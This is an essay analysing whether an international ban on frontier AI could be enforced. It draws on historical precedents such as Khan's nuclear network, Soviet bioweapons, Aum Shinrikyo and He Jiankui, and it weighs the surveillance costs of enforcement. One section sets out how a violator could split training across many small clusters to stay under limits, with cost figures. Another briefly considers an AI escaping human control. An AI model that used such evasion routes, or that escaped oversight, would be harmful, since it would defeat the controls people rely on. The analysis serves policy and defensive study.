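In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that if developers publish their methods, more of them will be close to the frontier, because those with the same algorithms differ mainly in compute and data. A leader that takes the six months it needs to make its AI safe may then lose its lead. If there are enough close rivals, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

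Whether sharing ideas favours small groups depends on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, rich companies and governments have the advantage. If computing is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could supply it by building on what others have shared. Bostrom suggests that a group's chance of winning might then be roughly proportional to its size, but that large groups would have a more than proportional advantage in a secretive field, where each group has to discover everything itself. If a group's chance in a secretive field grew with the square of its size, a team of ten would have a ten-thousandth of the chance of a team of a thousand, compared with a hundredth in an open field.

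### One training run across many sites

Training usually needs fast connections between chips, because the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the model. Some newer methods allow training across sites that are far apart, because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and the operator combines the copies only occasionally. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to do this efficiently.

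A violator could use these methods to keep every site below the legal limit. Repeating the Grok 4 run in a year would take about 28,000 H100s, or about 1,750 clusters of 16, and cost nearly $900 million. If better methods cut the compute tenfold, it would take 175 clusters and about $88 million. A hundredfold cut would reduce this to 18 clusters and $9 million. These figures exclude the extra computing needed to spread the work across clusters.

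Distributed training doesn't help a curious researcher much, since the researcher would still have to pay for every chip. It is more useful to a state or a rich company that can buy the hardware but can't hide a large building.

Barnett suggests several responses. A government could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, since a site usually has to hold a copy of the model it is training. It could lower the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored, which would mean inspecting many more of them. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of data that training across several sites might produce, though a skilled violator might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the organisers, who have to coordinate all the sites.

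### Do the leaders gain too?

Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so a small group may match older leading models without ever getting close to the newest. Suppose a group has a thousandth of the leader's compute and never buys another chip. If methods improve sixfold a year, it can match the leader's present model in 3.9 years. But if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, it will be about 500 times larger by then, and the small group will have only 1/500,000 as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if compute keeps growing at this rate, the largest models of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as those of early 2026.

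Leading developers also keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, while shared improvements account for only a 7.5-fold gain over the period it covers. This suggests that good methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. A violator could hire someone who knows these methods but couldn't learn them from published papers.

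On this view, law-abiding developers can use their lead to find security holes before criminals have models good enough to exploit them, and governments can use it to learn which requests to watch for. This is a good argument where defenders can act before criminals catch up. If criminals are six months behind, a software company that finds and repairs a flaw within a month is in a strong position.

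Even when defenders find and fix a flaw first, users remain exposed until they receive the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them.

The argument fails when the danger depends on a model's absolute capability. A model that can help somebody make a germ that kills millions is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. The better model has to produce a defence, which somebody then has to manufacture and get to everyone. In his paper on openness, Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make one, he would expect somebody to release it eventually, much as he would expect cities to be destroyed if nuclear weapons were easy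 to make.

An AI that escapes human control could be dangerous in the same way. A leading developer might be able to contain it with a safe superintelligence, but perhaps not with a model that is only somewhat better. A model that can do AI research by itself would add to the problem, because a small group could run it on a few chips to find better methods. This would give the group some of the research capacity that now keeps the leading developers ahead.

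A policy of staying ahead is therefore much better suited to fraud and ordinary hacking than to engineered germs or uncontrollable AI. A policy to prevent those last two has to keep small developers below a fixed level of capability, however far ahead the leaders are.

### If the research slows down

All these projections assume that the world's AI companies keep developing AI. A ban that halted frontier training would slow the followers, who would have no new leading models to copy and no successful project showing that higher capability was possible. If a halt cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold reduction would take 17 years instead of 3.9.

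A limit on large training runs would slow some research even if no law restricted ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Researchers without large clusters couldn't easily tell which improvements would work at scale, but they could still work on better data and on methods for small models.

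That is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It guesses that outlawing publication would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

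The 99.9 per cent figure is a guess. If 10,000 people have the skills to contribute, deterring 99.9 per cent of them would leave ten. There is some reason to expect strong deterrence in universities and companies. Bostrom observes that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, which secret work on a forbidden topic would not do. Funding, publication and hiring are also fairly visible, so an authority could restrict them without searching anyone's home.

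A state laboratory would be harder to restrain, because it can pay its researchers and protect them from arrest, and no government is keen to let foreign inspectors into its military research. Barnett sees one advantage for the inspectors: so few people can now advance the frontier of AI that a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. Interviewing them would work less well if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

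This advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. A government with such a system wouldn't need to recruit famous scientists, and a ban aimed at people wouldn't cover most of the research.

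## What past bans on dangerous technologies achieved

Toby Ord is encouraged by scientific moratoriums that have held, and Bill Joy was encouraged by America's decision to give up biological weapons. Opponents of an AI ban can answer that Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear bombs anyway. The most useful evidence comes from cases where people tried to break a ban, since almost any ban will hold if nobody wants to break it.

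### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now, with about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to Bostrom, no terrorist group or other private body has ever possessed one, as far as anyone knows. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since many countries never wanted one or relied on an ally that had one.

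Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did more than anyone else to help countries get round the rules. In 1972 he joined a Dutch company that worked on gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Within a week, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he had visited an enrichment plant that he wasn't cleared to enter. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Even with these and a government's money, Pakistan needed about ten years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

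The authorities had several chances to stop Khan. Dutch intelligence was watching him from the early 1970s, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could learn more. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, but the pressure stopped after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistan's help. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal because he hadn't received a proper summons.

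In the mid-1980s A.Q. Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed so that he could sell the rest. By 1989 the CIA knew that he had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, but its analysts thought this was a one-off (Treverton and Arms, *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*). He went on to supply North Korea and Libya. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, explain why nobody stopped him even when the signs had become clear. Washington couldn't or wouldn't show Pakistan enough evidence, and Pakistan was afraid of disrupting the laboratory that made its own bomb material. Khan had been exporting for about 16 years when, in October 2003, Britain and the United States had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy.

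Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges with about 100 different components each, or roughly a million parts. A plant with that many centrifuges could have enriched enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it didn't yet have the parts to complete a single machine from that order. The bomb design was much easier to deliver. Libya had drawings of almost an entire Chinese warhead, and it reportedly gave them to inspectors in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothes shop.

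Many of Khan's main suppliers were well-off Western businessmen who wanted money, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), which draws on reporting by the journalist Steve Coll. They exploited gaps in export laws and sold equipment that also had innocent uses. A Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. The businessmen had a lot to lose, so stricter enforcement might well have deterred them. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

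Khan's customers were sometimes more cautious than he was. In 1990 a man claiming to represent him offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enriching uranium. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and wanted a sample first, which they later told inspectors they never received. The Gulf War began three months after the offer, so suspicion may not have been the only reason the deal failed. But the episode suggests that sting operations could make even a government hesitate to buy smuggled chips or a stolen model.

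### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency's nuclear inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field in a year and checked more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. That is an average of about ten days per site. The inspectors keep track of some 250,000 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb after processing. If they lost track of just 0.001% of it, two or three bombs' worth would be missing.

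In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but didn't find its secret bomb programme, which was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. Governments then gave the IAEA stronger powers and methods, including swabs that pick up microscopic particles. In 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuges, and Iran had to explain that the equipment had come from Pakistan. But the inspectors knew where to look because Iranian exiles had revealed the enrichment plant the year before.

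Inspectors also need the government to let them in. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran has since let inspectors back into its Bushehr nuclear power station but not into the other important sites. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, which could be enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms each. In November 2026 the agency still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

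The air strikes damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, but outsiders now know less about its uranium than before. Enforcing an AI treaty by bombing data centres would create a worse version of this problem. The strikes would destroy chips that take years to replace, but a surviving copy of the model could be anywhere, and the inspectors would probably have to leave.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

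The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The United States had announced the end of its programme in 1969 and was already destroying its stocks. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme.

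The Soviet biological weapons program became by far the largest any nation had undertaken, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories could make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of receiving the order. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile, so the weapons threatened Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

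The Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to detect because it needed no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, and because a factory that makes germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Even an accident didn't expose it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the laboratory.

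In October 1989, after the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years, the director of one of the programme's main laboratories defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS.

The record of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, gives little reason to hope that insiders would expose a secret AI project. Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly germs. If all of them knew what they were working on and only one defected in 14 years, the chance that a given expert would defect in a given year was between 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 28,000. At that rate, a secret project with 287 people, as many as OpenAI named in its GPT-4 paper, would have a 1 or 2 per cent chance of being exposed each year. A single defection is a poor basis for a statistic,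 and most governments watch their scientists less closely than the Soviet Union did. Still, the estimated rate is far below the 1 per cent chance per person that would make a leak from a project of that size almost certain.

The defection did not end the programme either. British and American leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying it, though Soviet documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it down, but he left the same officers in charge. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors, then let the negotiations drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

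American and European programmes achieved more by paying to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural laboratories to civilian work. The donors gained access to the laboratories and could see that the work had become legitimate. If a government is caught with a secret AI project, it might be worth offering to employ its researchers and share some computing power for lawful use, alongside the threats.

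Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had continued its biological weapons programme. The timing is consistent with American restraint having encouraged Soviet cheating, but the Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. Until 1971, American officials also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and doubts that this affected their decision. Still, neither country had any way to prove to the other that it had stopped.

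### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse and that only its members would survive it. That makes his inner circle one of the closest real examples of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, a doctor and a trained virologist. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its attempts at biological attacks, drawing on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted with imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). In 1990 members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they thought was botulinum toxin near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. The cult may have made 450 tonnes of the liquid. Nobody became ill, not even a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and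 almost drowned. An attempt with anthrax in 1993 also failed, probably because the cult never had a dangerous strain.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the cult lacked practical skill. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas somebody with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following instructions. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

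The police could have discovered the cult's weapons work much earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained that a foul-smelling jelly was raining down around one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. The police had unintentionally disrupted the work in 1990, when they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The others took this as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. The biological work didn't start again in earnest until 1992.

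The threat of prison had some effect even on cult members who wanted to bring about the end of the world, because a raid would have spoiled their plans. Bleek also thinks the cult grew bolder each time it got away with something, and suggests that police may prevent a group's larger crimes by responding firmly to its smaller ones.

### Gene-edited babies and human cloning

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, wanted to be the first to create gene-edited babies. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and he edited their embryos' DNA to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade doctors to implant such embryos, but the guidelines carried no criminal penalty of their own. One of the women gave birth to twin girls in 2018.

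He needed a fertility clinic, which should have been a good safeguard. But a court later found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethics approval and that some of the doctors hadn't known what they were implanting. Several American scientists knew of the plan or the pregnancy, and at least one told him he disapproved, but none warned the public. In November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a register of clinical trials and published the story. He announced the births almost at once. The project had lasted about 20 months, and he had always intended to make it public.

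The court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. The punishment came too late to protect the twins and a third child, born in 2019, but it may have discouraged imitators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too. He talked about asking for official permission, but the health ministry said it was too soon, and he has announced no births.

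Human reproductive cloning has been possible in principle since 1996, when Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned it, and Britain set a penalty of up to ten years in prison. At the end of 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human.

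The law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has never had a federal ban on human cloning and nobody seems to have cloned a baby there either. The difficulty of cloning probably mattered more. The Scottish team got one lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women would need dozens of volunteers and would have to explain their miscarriages.

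Few people wanted a clone enough to put up with that, and scientists had lawful alternatives. Britain allowed them to clone human embryos for research under licence, as long as nobody implanted one. This rule resembles the narrow prohibition Kurzweil accepted when he argued against Joy, and it gave scientists little reason to work in secret.

### What stopped people and what didn't

| Case | Time before exposure | Who exposed it | What held the violator back |
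|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's nuclear exports | About 16 years | British and American intelligence | Centrifuges need many specialised parts |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years after the convention took effect | A defector | Very little |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 5 years after the first spraying | The cult, by attacking | Lack of skill with bacteria |
| Gene-edited babies | About 20 months | A journalist, then the scientist himself | The need for a clinic and volunteers |
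| Human cloning | No confirmed breach | – | A very high failure rate |

Routine inspection was not what first uncovered the violation in any of these cases. In two of them nobody had the right to inspect, and Pakistan had never joined the nuclear treaty. Inspectors were most useful after somebody else had told them where to look, when they could test a government's explanation and force it to give a better one. The table also overstates how well detection works, because it can't include undiscovered violations.

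The violators who lasted longest worked for a government or had one protecting them. Lack of knowledge did little to stop any of them. Khan copied his blueprints, and Soviet scientists learned a good deal from American books and from reports that the US Defense Department had carelessly published. The long delays and failures usually came from the physical work.

Technical difficulty alone explains the outcome for cloning fairly well, but it doesn't explain what happened in Libya or the Soviet Union. Libya had the money, the plans and a willing seller for its nuclear programme, and would probably have had a working plant within a few years if nobody had seized the shipment. The Soviet biological weapons programme was within the state's abilities, and the ban failed to stop it. The nuclear rules gave other countries a reason to refuse to sell parts, and those refusals were a serious obstacle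 because the parts were hard to make. Biological weapons didn't depend on parts that were as hard to make, and the convention banning them had no inspectors to make up for that.

### How far this carries over to AI

Frontier AI now looks more like nuclear weapons than biological weapons. A developer needs a very large site and chips that only a few factories can make, just as A. Q. Khan needed special steel and precision machinery. American export controls on chips resemble the controls on centrifuge parts, and front companies evade both. If the comparison holds, a treaty has a fair chance of holding back private groups and weaker states for some years.

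Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, building one still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls at least threefold a year, on the lower estimates. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen that fast, 25 kilograms in 1970 would have become about 100 grams by 1975, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably not have lasted the decade. As AI needs less hardware, controlling it becomes more like controlling biological weapons, where a small laboratory with ordinary equipment might be breaking the rules.

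Forbidden AI work is also harder to recognise. Inspectors can swab a centrifuge for uranium, but a chip used in a forbidden training run carries no comparable trace unless somebody designed it to keep a record. The same chips can also run lawful chatbots, just as the equipment in a vaccine factory can also be used to make biological weapons. This is a strong reason not to follow the biological convention in leaving out verification.

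A stolen AI model is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design. The drawings Libya received in two shopping bags were no use until it could make bomb material, but an AI model's parameters are the finished product, and a thief would need only a few chips to run them. Germs, like model files, can multiply from a small sample, but Aum's members couldn't get them to work as weapons, whereas running a downloaded model takes only modest skill. Training a new frontier model still takes plenty of the practical knowledge that Aum lacked, so Aum's failure is more reassuring about people who build models than about people who copy them.

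Far more money is also at stake in AI. Khan reportedly received over $100 million from Libya, and OpenAI plans to spend about 500 times that on computing in 2026. No large industry stood to profit from cloning people or selling germ weapons, so the temptation to break those bans was small. Commercial value also helps enforcers a little, since a company can't advertise a forbidden AI.

He Jiankui resembles the curious or ambitious AI researcher more than the other violators do. He wanted recognition, so he was bound to expose himself, and prison was a real punishment for him. A law with clear criminal penalties might have stopped him beforehand. But his colleagues stayed silent, and AI researchers might do the same. His colleagues had no duty to report him and no obvious authority to call, and an AI law could give researchers both.

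A ban on superintelligence may differ most from past bans in how much harm one breach could do. He Jiankui changed the genes of three children, which was a serious wrong to them but not a danger to the world. After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs, although South Africa later dismantled its own. That is about one new nuclear state every 14 years. Most people would call this a partial success because none of the four has used a bomb in war. The same record would be a failure for superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system would be fatal.

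An AI treaty could still provide a useful delay. If breaches came at random and as often as nuclear ones, the treaty would have about a 49 per cent chance of lasting ten years without a breach, and about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 30. The delay until 2040 proposed by the AI Futures Project would have a little better than a one in three chance. Four cases are too few for a precise forecast, and the nuclear rate looks optimistic for the later years because the hardware AI requires is shrinking. The rate may be too pessimistic for the first few years, because nearly all advanced chips still come from a handful of companies.

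### The bans that nobody survived

History may make bans look better than they are, because if someone had broken one and killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Any civilization that studies its past will find only failures it survived, however dangerous its technologies were.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in a safe world each ban on a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance of failing fatally, and in a dangerous world the chance is 10 per cent. A civilization gets through five bans with a probability of

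0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 95% in the safe world, and 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59% in the dangerous one.

Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely, and who treats survival as ordinary evidence, should now be 62 per cent confident of living in the safe one. Someone who thinks she could only have found herself among the survivors would stay at 50 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which of them is right, but even the higher figure is not very reassuring, because five bans are too few to show that a sixth will hold.

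The objection applies much less to the historical evidence about cheating. People would have been around to record the Soviet deception whether it had lasted four years or forty, and the same goes for Khan's 16 years and the untested samples in Tokyo. These cases are reasonable evidence of how violators hide, who exposes them and what slows them down, but poor evidence of how bad a breach could be, since the worst breaches would have left no one to record them.

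The record of unrestricted technologies is no more representative than the record of bans, because survivors can only remember technologies that didn't kill them. This is a problem for opponents of a ban, who sometimes point out that earlier warnings about new technology came to nothing.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers the related argument that if there were an easy way to destroy the world, it would have happened by now. He finds this fairly reasonable for natural accidents, but it is much weaker when somebody is searching deliberately. Even over billions of years, only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have occurred by chance, while an expert who understood water could go straight to any dangerous ones. Aum's failure offers only limited reassurance, because its members searched with money and enthusiasm but little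 understanding. A laboratory that broke a ban on superintelligence would start with everything that AI researchers have already published.

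## What complete enforcement would cost in surveillance and concentrated power

Tokyo's police didn't test Aum's samples, and the Dutch let Khan go home with his blueprints. Countries often survive mistakes like these. But if one reckless person could build an AI that ended civilization, the authorities would have to stop everyone who tried. Because they couldn't know beforehand who would try, they would have to watch everybody.

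Of Bostrom's two remedies, preventive policing would stop individuals inside each country, and global governance would overrule states that refused to cooperate.

Preventing some dangers would require both surveillance and concentrated power. If one person with a home-made germ could kill billions, every country would have to watch its citizens closely. A country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would put all the others at risk. Bostrom compares such a country, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

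Bostrom doesn't say that the world should do this. He leaves the objections outside his paper's scope, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that people often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a germ of that kind. That is a little too narrow, since Bostrom says the world would need real-time worldwide surveillance to be generally able to cope with inventions that let many people cause mass destruction. But his claim still depends on such inventions being possible.

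### The High-tech Panopticon

In Bostrom's example of complete surveillance, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. AI software checks the video and sound for suspicious activity. If it finds any, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them.

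Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output if it cost about $140 a person each year. He assumes the $140 and doesn't estimate the real cost. He thinks the system could pay for itself at that price by preventing ordinary crime. For 8.2 billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, which is about 90,000 times Avellar and Grunewald's highest cost estimate for a network that checks where AI chips are.

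False alarms would be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million would be about 8,200 people worldwide. If the software flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each day, it would raise about 820,000 false alarms daily and put roughly one person in 28 under suspicion over a year.

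As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests the system could remove names from each suspicious video, show it to 100 random citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigating. With that many false alarms, everyone on Earth would have to watch a video of a stranger about once every 100 days.

Bostrom also considers locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. About 99 of every 100 people imprisoned near that threshold would be innocent. He expects that the public would strongly support such a policy after a few great cities had been destroyed, though he isn't recommending it.

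The Panopticon may not work well against AI. Bostrom says that the effectiveness of surveillance depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is and whether observers can tell it from lawful behaviour. Training a model can take months, which gives the police time. But somebody training a forbidden model looks much like any other programmer, and the software would have to interpret the code on her screen to tell the difference.

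### Abuse and radicalization

Kelsey Piper argued in a 2018 Vox article about Bostrom's paper that universal surveillance wouldn't stop the police from enforcing laws selectively or governments from criminalising legitimate conduct. It could easily make selective enforcement worse. If a tag recorded every minor offence, an official could find grounds to arrest almost anyone, so his choice of whom to pursue would matter even more.

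Bostrom's argument partly addresses this concern. It supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. He also suggests dividing control of the system among several independent bodies, so that it could operate only if all of them agreed. But there is no such consensus against building superintelligence. Large companies openly do research towards it, and many well-informed people expect it to do more good than harm. A government that used the Panopticon to enforce a ban on it would be policing a disputed activity, which is much closer to what Piper feared.

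In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few who want destruction. Governments that gradually extended surveillance until it became oppressive might therefore create more of the people they were trying to catch.

Ćirković names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He uses the novel only as an illustration and offers no data. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's main ally is an American billionaire who came to hate humanity through radical environmentalism. Outside fiction, Aum also recruited in a democracy.

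Still, a simple calculation shows when the effect would matter. If surveillance multiplies the number of would-be destroyers by m and stops a share s of them, the number who get through changes by a factor of

m × (1 − s).

If surveillance doubles the number of people it has to stop, stopping 99 per cent of them cuts the number who get through to 2 per cent of what it was, while stopping 40 per cent raises it by 20 per cent. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against weak or half-built surveillance. But if there were 8,200 such people to begin with, even the better system would let 164 through, which is far too many if one person is enough to do the harm.

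Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that an unlucky world might need the Panopticon. He would first try to draw people out of extremist movements and to map possible technologies, so that governments could recognise dangerous ones before anyone built them.

Governments could also build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused until a danger appeared. Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would make oppression more likely, but he argues that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a much worse one in a crisis. That is possible, but he also concedes that other governments might copy the system without its safeguards.

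### The danger of a single authority

Bostrom also warns that if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, no independent country would be left to show that something else worked better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government couldn't escape by moving abroad.

The economist Robin Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* observes that civilizations and empires seem to rise and then decay, and asks whether global governance leaves enough room for competition to avoid this. His *Dangers of Competent Governance* proposes judging governance by three criteria: preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. A global AI authority might enforce a compute threshold very effectively but be slow to notice that the threshold was wrong, because no country could try a different rule and show the results.

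Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He thought it was fine for Bostrom to look for new advantages of stronger governance, but said people should also look for new disadvantages. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, because he had never seen data showing this. He quoted Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

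The lack of a trend is only mildly reassuring, because a chart of bombs up to 1944 wouldn't have predicted Hiroshima. Hanson's point about extreme scenarios is stronger. A reckless AI project might end civilization, and a world government might become a permanent tyranny. Nobody has a good way to weigh these risks against each other, so considering only one of them is misleading. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that writing about how to reach the best futures, some of which might justify radical measures, pays too little attention to how institutions develop.

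In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom says that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", and one of his worries is that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause might also never end, since an authority that owed its power to the pause would have a motive to prolong it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

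Bostrom's simple model, in which people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, gives an idea of how much permanence would cost. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a pause would lower this to 5 per cent but has a chance q of becoming permanent. If the waiting time itself is short enough to ignore, the pause gives people now alive a longer life expectancy only if

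(1 − q) × 0.95 × 1,400 + q × 40 > 0.80 × 1,400,

which is true when q is below about 16 per cent. If building it now had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the pause would be worth it for any q below about 49 per cent. The risks are invented, and the model leaves out future generations, but it shows that people who fear a permanent ban and people who fear superintelligence can both be reasoning sensibly.

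### Four degrees of intrusion

A government can do a good deal to enforce limits on AI without putting a camera around anyone's neck.

| Measure | What it could catch | What it would miss | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large data centres | Frontier training runs at known sites | Hidden sites and small clusters | Operators of a few hundred sites, perhaps over a thousand, and their customers |
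| Registering all advanced chips | Anyone who gathers thousands of new chips | Smuggled chips, and models that need only a few | Every company, university or person who owns one |
| Restricting publication of research | Open work on forbidden methods | Private work and secret state laboratories | Tens of thousands of specialists, their students and publishers |
| Searching private computers | Downloaded models and small training runs | Well-hidden copies | Nearly everyone |

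Monitoring large data centres is the easiest of these to defend. There are probably fewer sites above 10 megawatts than the 1,400 or so that nuclear inspectors already check. A power meter doesn't reveal what anyone typed into a chatbot, although inspectors who examine the computing work more closely might see customers' data. A chip register would affect more people, but it would mostly record who owns each expensive chip and where it is, as a vehicle register does for vehicles.

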